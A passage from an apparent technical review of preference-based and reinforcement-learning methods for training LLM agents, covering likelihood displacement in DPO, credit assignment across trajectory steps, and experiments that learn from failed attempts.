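Attempts sampled from the reference model must lose log-probability on average, but this average includes failures. If the agent solves a task 30% of the time, all its successes can become 3.3 times as likely if the failures disappear. The identity therefore does not imply that successes must become less likely, and Razin and colleagues found datasets on which the preferred responses became more likely.

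### Similar pairs do the most damage

To rule out the usual explanations, Razin and colleagues used one prompt per run, with one-word answers. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They ran SFT on the preferred answer, then DPO on a single pair, and averaged the results over ten prompts. The table gives the preferred answer's probability before DPO and at its lowest point during training.

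| Model | Preferred over rejected | Before | Lowest point | Opposing or doubtful answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 | 0.27 | – |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 | 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 | 0.03 | – |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

When the two answers had opposite meanings, the probability mostly went to other spellings of the preferred answer, such as "yes" in lower case. When they had similar meanings, it often went to an answer with the opposite meaning.

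This can happen because of how a model scores tokens. It turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state $h$, and gives each token $v$ a logit equal to the inner product of $h$ with the token's vector $W_v$. A DPO step moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}$, from the rejected token towards the preferred one. As a toy case, suppose the vectors are single numbers on a scale from disagreement to agreement, with Never at −2, No at −1 and Yes at 1. Training the model to prefer No to Never then moves $h$ towards agreement, which changes the logits of Never, No and Yes in the proportions −2, −1 and +1. No's logit falls less than Never's, as the loss requires, but Yes's logit rises.

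For longer responses, the hidden states matter too. Let $h^+_k$ be the hidden state from which the model predicts the $k$-th token of the preferred response, and $h^-_k$ the same for the rejected one. Razin and colleagues derived the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_k h^+_k,\; \sum_{k} h^-_{k} \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_k h^+_k \Big\|^2 .$$

A higher CHES score means that the two responses in a pair are more similar, and it predicts more displacement. In a test on general chat data, models were trained on sets of 512 pairs taken from different points in the ranking. The preferred responses lost more probability in sets with higher scores and gained probability in those with the lowest scores. Simpler measures, such as the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, barely predicted these changes.

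The raw score also tends to be higher when the rejected response is longer than the preferred one. That could matter for agents, whose failures are often long, but Razin and colleagues did not test this on agents.

### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues used DPO to try to make chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. They sampled two responses to each request, had a judge model label each as a refusal or not, and marked the refusal as preferred. When both responses had the same label, a reward model chose between them. Training instead lowered the refusal rate of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%, and that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%. These rates were measured on the training requests, so the drop was not just a failure to generalise.

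The models already refused most requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. DPO then lowered the probability of one refusal to favour another, much as it had lowered the probability of Never to favour No. Training only on pairs of two refusals caused the drop, and so did training only on pairs of two non-refusals.

Razin and colleagues then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. DPO on this subset raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% of pairs worked about as well, but keeping more made DPO lower the refusal rate again.

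If a verifier labels each attempt only as a success or a failure, every preference pair contains one of each, which should prevent the closest equivalent of this problem in agents. Graded rewards can bring the problem back by allowing two failures to be paired, such as purchases with rewards of 0.5 and 0. The loss does not prevent any probability the pair loses from going to a third failure.

### The same problem in reinforcement learning and search agents

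GRPO also lowers the probability of failures, which it samples from the current policy. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether sampling this way prevents displacement on mathematics problems. For each problem, they started from the same model, made one GRPO update and measured the change in the probability of the correct solutions. On many problems that probability rose very little, and on some it fell. The smallest gains came on problems where the failures were nearly right or had the right answer in the wrong format.

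Ignoring the failures usually made the probability of correct solutions rise much more, but it lowered the average benchmark score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model by 1.3%. Failures evidently carry useful information even when they limit this rise, so the probability of correct solutions is a poor guide on its own to how well a model will perform.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, found a more severe version of this problem in agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. In the run they describe, the probability of correct trajectories at first stayed flat, then fell slowly between steps 60 and 120. The reward was still rising during those steps, so a developer who watched only the reward would have missed the early warning. The probability then dropped sharply, the gradients exploded and training collapsed.

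Failed trajectories often began with a good search. By step 140, the first search in about 60% of them retrieved the same documents as the first search in a successful trajectory. GRPO gives every action in a failed trajectory the same negative weight, so it penalised these good searches too. DPO on whole trajectories has a similar weakness, because a shared opening cancels out of the loss only if both trajectories word it identically, and two good searches may well be worded differently.

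Their remedy adds a penalty whenever an action in a non-failing trajectory loses probability. Without the penalty, training collapsed within 300 steps on all four models they tried, but it stayed stable once the penalty was added. Average accuracy over seven question sets rose from 33.6% to 44.1% for the 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model and from 39.6% to 48.3% for the 7-billion one, even though the lower figures are GRPO's scores at its best checkpoint before collapse. These results make displacement a plausible cause of the collapse but don't prove it, since the penalty also limits how fast the policy can change. The evidence also comes only from GRPO, and DPO-trained agents might behave differently.

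### What each remedy changes

Most fixes for this problem in DPO change the loss. In the opening example, standard DPO gives the same loss to an update that lowers the probability of both trajectories and to one that raises the probability of the successful trajectory. The table compares these two updates under three modified losses, with the likelihood term calculated for a successful trajectory of 10 tokens.

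| Loss | Success −2, failure −7 | Success +2, failure −3 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.474 | 0.474 |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.079 | 0.079 |
| DPO-Shift, factor 0.75 | 0.544 | 0.503 |
| DPO with a likelihood term, $\alpha = 1$ | 1.674 | 1.274 |

Raising $\beta$ ties the model more closely to the reference. After the update in the opening example, the pair still has 76% of its original weight in the gradient when $\beta = 0.1$, but only 15% when $\beta = 0.5$, so later updates on it are smaller. This limits how far the probabilities move but not in which direction. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) instead replaces the Kullback–Leibler divergence in the penalty with measures chosen to resist displacement.

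The added likelihood term directly pushes up the probability of the success. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, it prevented the drop in refusals, though filtering by CHES raised refusals further. Training agents may require a larger weight $\alpha$ on this term, because Pang and colleagues divide it by the length of the success. In a success of 1,000 tokens, the term therefore pushes up each token's probability a hundredth as hard as in one of 10 tokens.

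In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) multiply the failure's log-ratio by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1 to weaken the push against the failure. They prove that, to a first approximation, one step then changes the preferred response's log-probability by $(1-f)\,u_1$ more than a DPO step would. The number $u_1$ is positive when the gradients of the two responses point in similar directions, as they did for 71% of the chat pairs they checked. Lowering $f$ strengthens this effect but also narrows the gap between the two responses, so they recommend a value close to 1. DPO-Shift beat DPO on chat benchmarks, but those results are weak evidence of how it would perform on long trajectories.

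Filtering by similarity changes the data but not the loss. The most successful filter discarded at least 85% of the pairs, which may be too many when each pair requires two long attempts by an agent. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that pairs of similar responses may still hold useful information, even if a loss based on the gap between the two responses uses it badly.

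### Near misses and plausible mistakes

That objection has some experimental support. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, fine-tuned one copy of Mistral-7B on correct answers to multiple-choice science questions and another on wrong answers. For each question, they chose the option whose log-probability under the first copy most exceeded its log-probability under the second. Accuracy was 60% for the original model, 66% for the copy trained on correct answers and 81% for the two copies combined. The second copy learned most from plausible wrong answers to the same question, but even training it on wrong answers from an unrelated test brought the combined accuracy to about 70%.

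This design avoids displacement because the second copy learns to imitate wrong answers and no model learns to avoid them. But it can't easily generate text, and part of the gain may come from learning what test writers' wrong options look like.

Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, tested plausible mistakes as the rejected answers in DPO. They used reinforcement learning with a reversed reward to train a model to write well-structured, convincing solutions that end in a wrong answer. They then paired correct solutions from each of three GRPO-trained models with either these mistakes or ordinary failed samples. The table shows results averaged over seven benchmarks, mostly in mathematics.

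| Model | GRPO only | Then DPO with ordinary failures | Then DPO with plausible failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.1 | 44.4 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.7 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.0 | 27.4 | 28.3 |

Training against ordinary failures made all three models worse, while training against plausible ones improved them by only 0.3 to 0.6 points over GRPO alone. For Qwen2.5-7B, Di and colleagues report an average improvement of 2.03%, but the seven scores rose by an average of 0.5 points, and three of them fell. The experiment therefore supports using plausible failures instead of ordinary ones more strongly than it supports adding DPO after GRPO. But the comparison between the two kinds of failure is confounded, because a separately trained model wrote the plausible ones.

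However, the plausible failures used as bad examples must actually be wrong. When Di and colleagues dropped the requirement that these examples have wrong answers, the average score over five mathematics benchmarks fell from 34.5 to 27.0, below the untrained model's 33.3. A verifier that wrongly rejects an agent's good attempts could do similar harm.

Near misses therefore seem to be both the most informative failures and the most likely to cause displacement. A near miss isolates the step that went wrong, but penalising the whole attempt also penalises its many good steps. At the other extreme, lowering the probability of absurd failures teaches the model little and, through the squeezing effect, risks strengthening its existing habits.

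### Training on failures alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, found that training only on failures can work well, even though lowering the probability of failed solutions can do so much damage. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems, sampling eight solutions per problem from the current model. One version learned only from the correct solutions, and another only from the incorrect ones.

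| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Successes only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Failures only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Failures, plus successes at a tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

Training only on failures achieved most of GRPO's gain in pass@1 and preserved the variety of the model's outputs, while training only on successes reduced it. AIME has only 30 problems, so the pass@256 differences there amount to a few problems, but the MATH results show the same contrast. Training only on successes resembles RFT with constantly refreshed samples, and the resulting drop in pass@256 is consistent with the loss of variety seen in repeated self-training.

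These results are compatible with displacement under DPO for several reasons. The first is that Zhu and colleagues sampled failures from the current model, so a mistake that the model makes once in a thousand attempts rarely enters the training data, and a mistake it has stopped making no longer does. A fixed DPO dataset contains the same failures on every pass, however improbable they have become, and squeezing is strongest when training pushes down failures that are already improbable. Refreshing the pairs should remove part of this difference.

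Before training, the model could also solve 97% of the MATH problems within 256 attempts, so probability taken from wrong solutions could often move to right ones. In the refusal experiment, by contrast, much of the probability taken from refusals went to harmful answers. The gains that Zhu and colleagues report may therefore depend on a strong starting model, and Zhu and colleagues tested only Qwen models. If an agent almost never solves its tasks, probability taken from its failures would be less likely to move to successes.

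Finally, Razin and colleagues track the probability of particular preferred responses, whereas pass@1 measures the total probability of all correct ones. The agent's success rate can therefore rise while one correct response becomes less likely, if the other correct responses together gain more probability than that one loses.

Using fresh failures reduces the risk but does not remove it, as the collapse of the search agents shows. Zhu and colleagues also saw performance decline when they trained on failures alone for hundreds of updates. It did not decline when they included successes at a tenth of the usual weight.

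## Learning from parts of a failed trajectory

A failed trajectory usually contains many sound actions, and a successful one may contain mistakes that happened not to matter. A verifier that checks only the outcome gives every action in a trajectory the same label. RFT therefore imitates the mistakes in a successful trajectory, and DPO on whole trajectories lowers the probability of sound actions in a failed one. Credit assignment is the task of working out which actions deserve credit or blame for the outcome. It lets developers penalise only the step that went wrong, or imitate only the good steps.

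### Finding the step that lost the task

Suppose a shopping agent has to buy a blue shirt in size medium and fails after five steps. To find the mistake, developers can restart the agent many times from the point just after each step and count how often it completes the task. Assume the agent succeeds in 60% of attempts from the start of the task.

| Step | Success rate afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|
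| 1. Searches for blue shirts | 60% | 0 |
| 2. Goes to the second page of results | 60% | 0 |
| 3. Opens a suitable shirt | 55% | −5 |
| 4. Selects size large | 5% | −50 |
| 5. Buys the shirt | 0% | −5 |

In reinforcement learning, the success rate after an action is its Q-value, $Q(s_t, a_t)$, and the change it brings about is its advantage:

$$A(s_t,a_t) = Q(s_t,a_t) - Q(s_{t-1},a_{t-1}).$$

If the environment responds unpredictably, this difference also includes luck.

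The task was lost at step 4, where selecting the wrong size lowered the success rate by 50 points. The purchase made failure certain but lowered the rate by only 5 points, since by then the agent would rarely have gone back to correct the size. Picking the step with the lowest success rate would therefore wrongly blame the purchase.

A few samples are enough to find a mistake this large. With eight continuations from each point, the agent would succeed about 4.4 times on average after step 3 and 0.4 times after step 4. Reliably telling a 60% success rate from 55% takes far more, about 800 continuations from each point. On long tasks, even eight continuations per point add many actions, about 3,500 for a 30-action attempt if each continued attempt also totals 30 actions. The environment also has to be able to restart from any of these points, which a live website usually can't do.

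### Correct solutions with bad steps

In mathematics, returning to an earlier step only requires cutting the text off there. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) used this in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* to study what models learn from correct and incorrect solutions. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote new problems modelled on GSM8K and MATH, together with solutions, and the team fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on them. The error rate fell slowly as the data grew, roughly in proportion to $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH, where $D$ is the number of problems. Doubling the data therefore removed about 10% of the errors on GSM8K and 3% on MATH.

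For RFT, the team then drew 100 solutions per problem from the fine-tuned DeepSeek-Math-7B, kept up to four correct and distinct ones, and trained the original pre-trained model on those. This worked about as well as SFT on twice as many problems with solutions from the stronger models. Having several solutions per problem was only part of the reason. With one solution per problem, training on the model's own solutions still beat training on those of GPT-4 and Gemini by more than 1%.

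Setlur and colleagues explain this by showing that the pre-trained model already gave a higher probability to solutions from a model trained from it, so it could learn from them with less memorisation. Singh and colleagues had offered a similar explanation for PaLM 2, although in their experiments a model's own solutions were not always the best training data.

When the team kept the problems fixed and increased the number of correct self-generated solutions from 10,000 to 50,000, accuracy levelled off, and on GSM8K it fell. They blame spurious steps, which are wrong or irrelevant steps in solutions that still reach the right answer. In one problem, the model had to work out how much more money a girl needed to buy a $100 wallet. Its solution doubled the price to $200 for no reason, ignored the result and correctly answered $5. RFT trains the model to repeat such steps, which may lead to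 a wrong answer on another problem.

To test this explanation, the team inserted steps that usually led to failure into solutions that still reached the correct answer. A model trained on the altered solutions did worse than the SFT model that had generated them. This shows that spurious steps can do serious harm when they are common, but not that the naturally occurring ones caused the levelling off.

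### Cutting a failure off at its worst step

When Setlur and colleagues ran standard DPO on correct solutions paired with arbitrary failures, the model did no better than after SFT, and adding more problems did not help. Tuning $\beta$ did not fully prevent performance from getting worse.

Their alternative, per-step DPO, follows a method from earlier work. For each problem, they took eight failed solutions and estimated the success rate after every step. They cut each failed solution off just after the first step with the lowest estimate. The shortened solution was the rejected response, and a complete correct solution was the preferred one.

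This brought the same improvement as about eight times as much of the original training data. Extra data helped slowly, so the gain in accuracy was smaller than that multiple suggests. Based on the fitted curves, eight times the data would remove about 27% of the errors on GSM8K and 10% on MATH. Per-step DPO also raised accuracy by more than 6% when it started from the model damaged by inserted spurious steps. In another version, the team also used correct solutions, cut off at their weakest step, as rejected responses, which lowered the error rate on MATH at every data size.

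Their estimates use the chance that at least one of five continuations succeeds. In the shopping example, this chance is 99%, 99%, 98%, 23% and 0% for steps 1 to 5. The small drop at step 3 nearly disappears, while the drop at step 4 grows to 75 points, so the serious mistake is easier to identify. The rule could still choose the purchase at step 5, which has the lowest true rate. But if the developers sampled only five continuations after step 4, all five would fail 77% of the time. In those cases, steps 4 and 5 would tie at zero, and the rule would choose step 4 because it comes first.

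### The link to advantage-weighted reinforcement learning

RFT gives every step in a success the same weight and every step in a failure none. Advantage-weighted reinforcement learning also imitates sampled steps, but weights each by how much it improved the chance of success:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_{\text{SFT}}}\Big[\sum_t \exp\!\big(A(s_t,a_t)/\beta\big)\,\log \pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

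Its best policy in each state is

$$\pi^*(a\mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{SFT}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\big(A(s,a)/\beta\big).$$

This has the same form as the solution behind DPO, except that the advantage of a single step replaces the reward for the whole attempt. Setlur and colleagues use this to prove that DPO on suitable pairs of steps has the same optimum as advantage-weighted reinforcement learning.

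In the shopping example, suppose the agent selects the right size two-thirds of the time, and succeeds 80% of the time after selecting the right size but 5% of the time after selecting the wrong one. The average success rate is the 55% in the table, so the advantages are +0.25 and −0.50. With $\beta = 0.5$, the weights are 1.65 and 0.37. The new policy would select the right size 90% of the time, and its success rate from that point would rise to about 72%.

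The proof assumes that the SFT model generated both steps in a pair and the partial solution they both continue. It also assumes noisy labels, with the better step marked as preferred with probability $\sigma(A^+ - A^-)$, where $A^+$ and $A^-$ are the advantages of the better and worse steps. In the example this probability is $\sigma(0.75)$, or 68%, whereas a practical method would prefer the right size every time. The advantages must also be accurate, and training must reach the optimum.

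The method that produced the eightfold gain does not meet these conditions. It compares a complete correct solution with a failed one cut off after the mistake, and the two generally share only the problem statement. The loss therefore still lowers the probability of the good steps before the mistake. The theorem explains why comparing individual steps should work, but it does not directly explain the measured gain.

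Accurate advantages also depend on the starting model. Setlur and colleagues showed this with a toy problem where a model writes out a path through a star-shaped graph. Only the first node after the centre is hard to choose, and the rest of the path can be copied from the input. Step-level DPO sharply reduced test errors when it started from an SFT model that was under-trained or trained for the right length of time. When it started from an over-trained model, it did no better than more SFT. The over-trained model had memorised the training graphs, so its continuations nearly always succeeded and the estimated advantages no longer distinguished the hard choice from the other steps. Developers who sample failures on the same tasks they used for SFT could have the same problem.

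### Checking that another action would have worked

These results all come from mathematics or toy problems. *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests a related idea on an 8-billion-parameter agent that researches questions on the web. Its method, CSO, avoids estimating the success rate after every step.

The method starts from the agent's own failed trajectories. At each step, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much stronger model, proposes five alternative actions, then scores them and the agent's original action from 0 to 1. A step is a candidate if the original scores below 0.45 and an alternative scores above 0.65. The agent then takes the alternative action and finishes the task by itself. If the agent succeeds, the alternative and original actions, which share the same history, become a preference pair for DPO. Only about 16% of steps end up in the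 training data.

Li and colleagues compared CSO with other methods on 103 text-only questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and 100 tasks from XBench-DeepSearch. The table gives accuracy averaged over three runs. ETO, Song and colleagues' method, pairs an expert's success with the agent's failure, and IPR compares steps from successful trajectories with the corresponding steps in failures.

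| Training after SFT | GAIA | XBench-DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9% | 23% |
| RFT | 34.9% | 20% |
| ETO | 38.9% | 22% |
| DPO on every step, using Claude's scores | 38.9% | 25% |
| IPR | 44.6% | 24% |
| CSO | 49.5% | 29% |

The gain over SFT on GAIA is 14 questions, which is substantial. The lead over IPR is five questions, which is so few that it could be partly chance.

Verifying the alternatives mattered more than selecting candidate steps by Claude's scores. Without verification, CSO produced 4,126 pairs and reached 43.6% on GAIA. With verification but no scoring, it produced 1,967 pairs and reached 48.5%. Using both raised the result only to 49.5% but cut the number of pairs to 671, so the main benefit of scoring is that it saves work.

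Even so, a successful alternative doesn't prove that the original action caused the failure. If the shopping agent returned to step 1 and repeated its original search, it would succeed 60% of the time, so replacing that search with an equally good one would usually "fix" the attempt too. A stricter test would also rerun the agent from the original action and compare the two success rates. Requiring the original action to have a low score probably removes many such cases, but the score relies on Claude's judgement.

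CSO also depends on Claude for better actions. When both actions in each pair came from the agent itself, accuracy on GAIA was 42.7%, a gain of 6.8 points over SFT and half the gain of the full method. The agent can therefore learn something from its own alternatives, but the full method's result combines learning from failures with learning from a stronger model.

Li and colleagues estimate that one round of CSO uses about 168 million tokens on top of the agent's initial attempts. DPO on every step uses 141 million, and ETO uses 212 million because it samples complete expert trajectories. If the 671 pairs came from one such round, each pair took about 250,000 extra tokens. Their breakdown lists scoring and verification but not the generation of Claude's alternatives, and it counts a token from Claude the same as a much cheaper one from the 8-billion-parameter agent.

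### Comparing actions without running them

Agentic-DPO, Chen and Yuille's method, pairs an expert's action with the agent's own wrong action in the same state. It requires fewer resources because it never executes the wrong action. The agent proposes four actions in each state, and the method uses the most probable valid one that differs from the expert's. Sampling more than four proposals added little.

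On τ-bench retail, where an agent serves simulated customers of an online shop, a 9-billion-parameter model succeeded on 21.7% of tasks after SFT, 41.4% after Agentic-DPO and 40.0% after GRPO. The difference between the last two is well within the variation between runs. An Agentic-DPO training step took 1.6 times as long as an SFT step, while a GRPO step took 13.6 times as long because GRPO samples complete attempts for every update. Chen and Yuille attribute Agentic-DPO's extra time to processing two actions per update, so the 1.6 figure may not include the time spent sampling the agent's proposals.

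Some of Agentic-DPO's gain comes from its varied action formats, which also help ordinary SFT, rather than from contrasting good actions with bad ones. On StableToolBench, a test of tool use, a 2-billion-parameter model scored 57.1% after ordinary SFT, 83.4% after SFT with varied formats and 90.9% after Agentic-DPO, so most of the improvement came from the formats. On τ-bench, the varied formats raised the 9-billion-parameter model only to 23.8%, so the preference training seems to have contributed much more.

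Agentic-DPO keeps an SFT term in its loss throughout training, similar to the likelihood term used by Pang and colleagues. Without this term, the 2-billion-parameter model's score on StableToolBench fell from 90.9% to 72.5%, so part of the gain over SFT may come from continued imitation of the expert.

Agentic-DPO does not execute alternative actions, so it has to treat any action that differs from the expert's as worse. This is reasonable when a task requires one particular tool with particular arguments, but less so for a web search, where several queries may work equally well. CSO would test whether an alternative query leads to success, whereas Agentic-DPO would train the agent against a good query because the expert used a different one.

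### Keeping the good steps of a teacher's failure

Developers can also use failures without DPO, by training the model to imitate the useful parts. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) does this with attempts to repair software. A stronger teacher model generated the attempts and the student was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, so both the RFT baseline and the new method are forms of distillation.

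Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, labelled the steps of each failed trajectory as good, unnecessary or harmful, without access to the attempt's outcome. During training, a mask removes the harmful steps from the SFT loss but leaves them in the student's context. The student can therefore learn how the teacher recovered from a mistake without learning to make the mistake. A blog post on the work, JetBrains Research's *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, gives an example in which the agent started editing code before it had reproduced the bug, contrary to its instructions. The mask covers that step, but the student still trains on the steps that follow.

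The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that each version solved, averaged over at least seven runs of the benchmark.

| Training data | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0% |
| 5,000 failures | 28.5% |
| 5,000 failures, harmful steps masked | 29.7% |
| 5,000 successes and 5,000 failures | 28.5% |
| 5,000 successes (RFT) | 30.9% |
| 5,000 successes and 5,000 failures, harmful steps masked in failures only | 32.2% |
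| 5,000 successes and 5,000 failures, harmful steps masked in both | 29.4% |

Even without a mask, training on the teacher's failures gave the student most of the gain over 7.0% that RFT did. A failed repair still contains many examples of how to search a codebase, use the tools and run tests. This result probably depends on the gap between teacher and student, since training on unfiltered self-generated trajectories badly hurt performance in *daVinci-Agency*.

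Masking improved on RFT by 1.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.3), but Slinko and colleagues found that models trained with different random seeds could differ by 1.1 points on average. Their evidence is stronger for training on failures alone, where they trained several models and masking added about 1.1 points. RFT and the full method both solved 45.8% of tasks at least once in seven attempts, so masking seems to have made the student more consistent without widening the range of tasks it could solve.

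On 444 steps that people had labelled, the critic found only 28% of the harmful ones, and about 40% of the steps it flagged were not harmful. Masking flagged steps in successful trajectories as well lowered the result to 29.4%, although the critic flagged only 4.1% of the steps in those trajectories. This extra masking may have removed actions that looked like detours but were necessary for the repair. Labelling the 5,000 failures cost $660, or about 13 cents each.

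Lan, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning*, also started from a teacher's failures, but tested the teacher's actions by letting the student continue from them. GPT-4 solved about 35% of their WebShop training tasks, and RFT with a smaller model left roughly half of the others unsolved. On many of the tasks left unsolved, the student bought something from the first page of results even when nothing there was suitable. GPT-4 had correctly moved to the next page, but then failed for another reason.

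Their method, EEF, places the student at evenly spaced points along the teacher's trajectory and lets it try to finish the task. Suppose the student succeeds after the teacher's first 10 actions, fails after 20 and succeeds again after 30. EEF keeps actions 1 to 10, which led to a state the student can handle. It drops actions 11 to 20, which seem to have caused trouble, and keeps 21 to 30 as an example of recovery. One WebShop failure by a GPT-3 model shows why recovery is worth learning. The model had to find a wall lamp, opened the page for a table lamp by mistake, and went back to the search page to correct the error.

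EEF makes only one run from each point per round, so chance affects these labels. In the blue shirt example, there is a 24% chance that the run from step 1 succeeds and the run from step 2 fails, even though step 2 did no harm. The method also needs an environment that can restart from a chosen state. On WebShop, the student trained with EEF succeeded on 62% of tasks, compared with 53.6% for RFT and 35.6% for GPT-4, the teacher whose failed runs supplied some of the actions it learned from.

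### Repairing an attempt

*Re-ReST* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) trains an agent partly on corrected versions of its own failures, and the main experiments use no stronger model. The agent makes three attempts at each training task. A second copy of the same base model, the reflector, reads each failure with feedback from the environment, such as unit test results, and writes a corrected version. If the correction passes the verifier, it joins the agent's own successes in the SFT data. The reflector trains partly on pairs of failed and successful attempts by the agent.

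With Llama-2-7B on ALFWorld, a household text game, the reflector raised the share of correct training samples from 11.2% to 48.0%. The agent's success rate in new environments was 8.9% before training, 37.3% after self-training on its successes and 51.4% with the repaired attempts added. Repair helps most where RFT is weakest, because a corrected failure can supply a success for a task that had none.

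Dou and colleagues tested whether more sampling could match repair on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require information from several Wikipedia articles. Llama-2-13B answered 20.0% correctly before training, 27.6% after self-training and 29.6% with repair. Increasing the number of attempts per question from three to six, without repair, solved more training questions, but still fewer than repair did, and final accuracy was also lower. However, the gain from repair was only 2 points on 500 questions, and they did not report the same control on ALFWorld, where the gain was much larger.

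Each failure and its corrected version also form a preference pair for DPO. Training on these pairs raised accuracy on HotpotQA from 29.6% to 31.0% but left the score on a set of Python programming problems unchanged at 56.4%. Repairs have a drawback similar to that of STaR's hints, because some corrections may rely on feedback that the reflector can use but the agent won't have when it first attempts a task.

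### Changing the goal

A trajectory that fails at one task may succeed at another. If an agent compares seven suppliers and finds that the best one slightly exceeds the price limit, it has failed the original request but has still made a valid comparison. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) turns such attempts into demonstrations by rewriting the instruction and leaving the trajectory unchanged. The idea comes from hindsight experience replay, a 2017 reinforcement learning technique.

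The method first discards failures that contain serious reasoning errors or nothing useful. A model then lists what the agent achieved and writes a request that the trajectory would satisfy, and a different model checks whether the trajectory satisfies it. The hair-treatment purchase that scored 0.5 on WebShop could become a success for a request that did not mention the "3pc" option. That example would teach the agent to buy a suitable product, but not to select the option when a customer asks for it.

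Ding collected 500 successful and 3,000 failed trajectories from GPT-3.5-turbo on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, and used them to train other models, so the first round is not self-training. The table gives Qwen2.5-7B's success rate on 200 held-out tasks.

| Training data | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 8.2% |
| Failures with their original goals | 13.9% |
| Successes only | 17.8% |
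| Failures given random goals | 20.4% |
| Successes and relabelled failures | 26.5% |

Accurate goals matter, since random ones lowered the result by 6.1 points. But even random goals did better than successes alone, so part of the gain may come from training on more trajectories. Human annotators judged 2.9% of the accepted goals invalid. Removing the confidence filter raised that share to 15.0% and lowered the success rate to 22.3%. Relabelling all 3,000 failures cost $2.98, excluding the cost of collecting them.

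AgentHER also adds DPO pairs that use the same trajectory twice, as the preferred response to the new goal and the rejected response to the original one. These pairs raised the success rate from 24.0% to 26.5%, although they do not fit the derivation of DPO, which requires the preferred and rejected responses to share the same instruction.

Two further rounds used the trained Qwen model's own failures, and only these rounds test whether an agent can improve by relabelling its own attempts. The success rate rose to 27.9% and then 28.2%. On 200 tasks, that is about three more successes in the first of these rounds and fewer than one in the second. Nearly all of the improvement had come from GPT-3.5-turbo's trajectories.

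## Experiments on agents: when self-generated data beats expert demonstrations

Many of the gains from partial failures depended on a stronger model, which supplied better actions or labelled the bad ones. To find out how useful an agent's own attempts are, researchers have to compare them with expert demonstrations. They can add the attempts to the demonstrations to see whether the agent improves on plain imitation, or train without the demonstrations to see whether the attempts can replace them. *Trial and Error* made both comparisons in 2024 using its method, ETO.

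### Adding failures to the demonstrations

In ETO, Song and colleagues first trained Llama-2-7B-Chat by SFT on demonstrations from three environments. People and GPT-4 provided the demonstrations for WebShop, and people provided them for ALFWorld. For ScienceWorld, a scripted solver produced the demonstrations and GPT-4 wrote the reasoning. After SFT, the agent attempted every training task once. If its reward differed from the expert's, the two trajectories became a preference pair for DPO. ETO repeats this cycle with the newly trained agent, and the results below come from two rounds on WebShop and ScienceWorld and one on ALFWorld.

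The RFT baseline added the agent's successes to the demonstrations and trained on both. Best-of-10 ran the SFT agent ten times on each test task and counted only the best attempt. The scores are average rewards out of 100. "Unseen" tasks differ from the training tasks in some important way, such as boiling lead when the training tasks involved boiling water.

| Method | WebShop | ScienceWorld, seen | ScienceWorld, unseen | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen |
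|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| SFT, best of 10 | 63.8 | 70.2 | 57.6 | 62.1 | 69.4 |
| RFT | 63.6 | 71.6 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 66.4 |
| PPO | 64.2 | 59.4 | 51.7 | 22.1 | 29.1 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 72.4 |

ETO had the highest score on every test set. Its largest gain over SFT was 12 points, on unseen ScienceWorld tasks, where RFT gained only 1.3. ETO's gain on these tasks was similar with two other base models (11.0 points for Llama-2-13B and 10.3 for Mistral-7B). In one task that required finding an animal, the SFT agent looked around the living room twice and then chose a finger painting, whereas the ETO agent went outside and found a frog egg.

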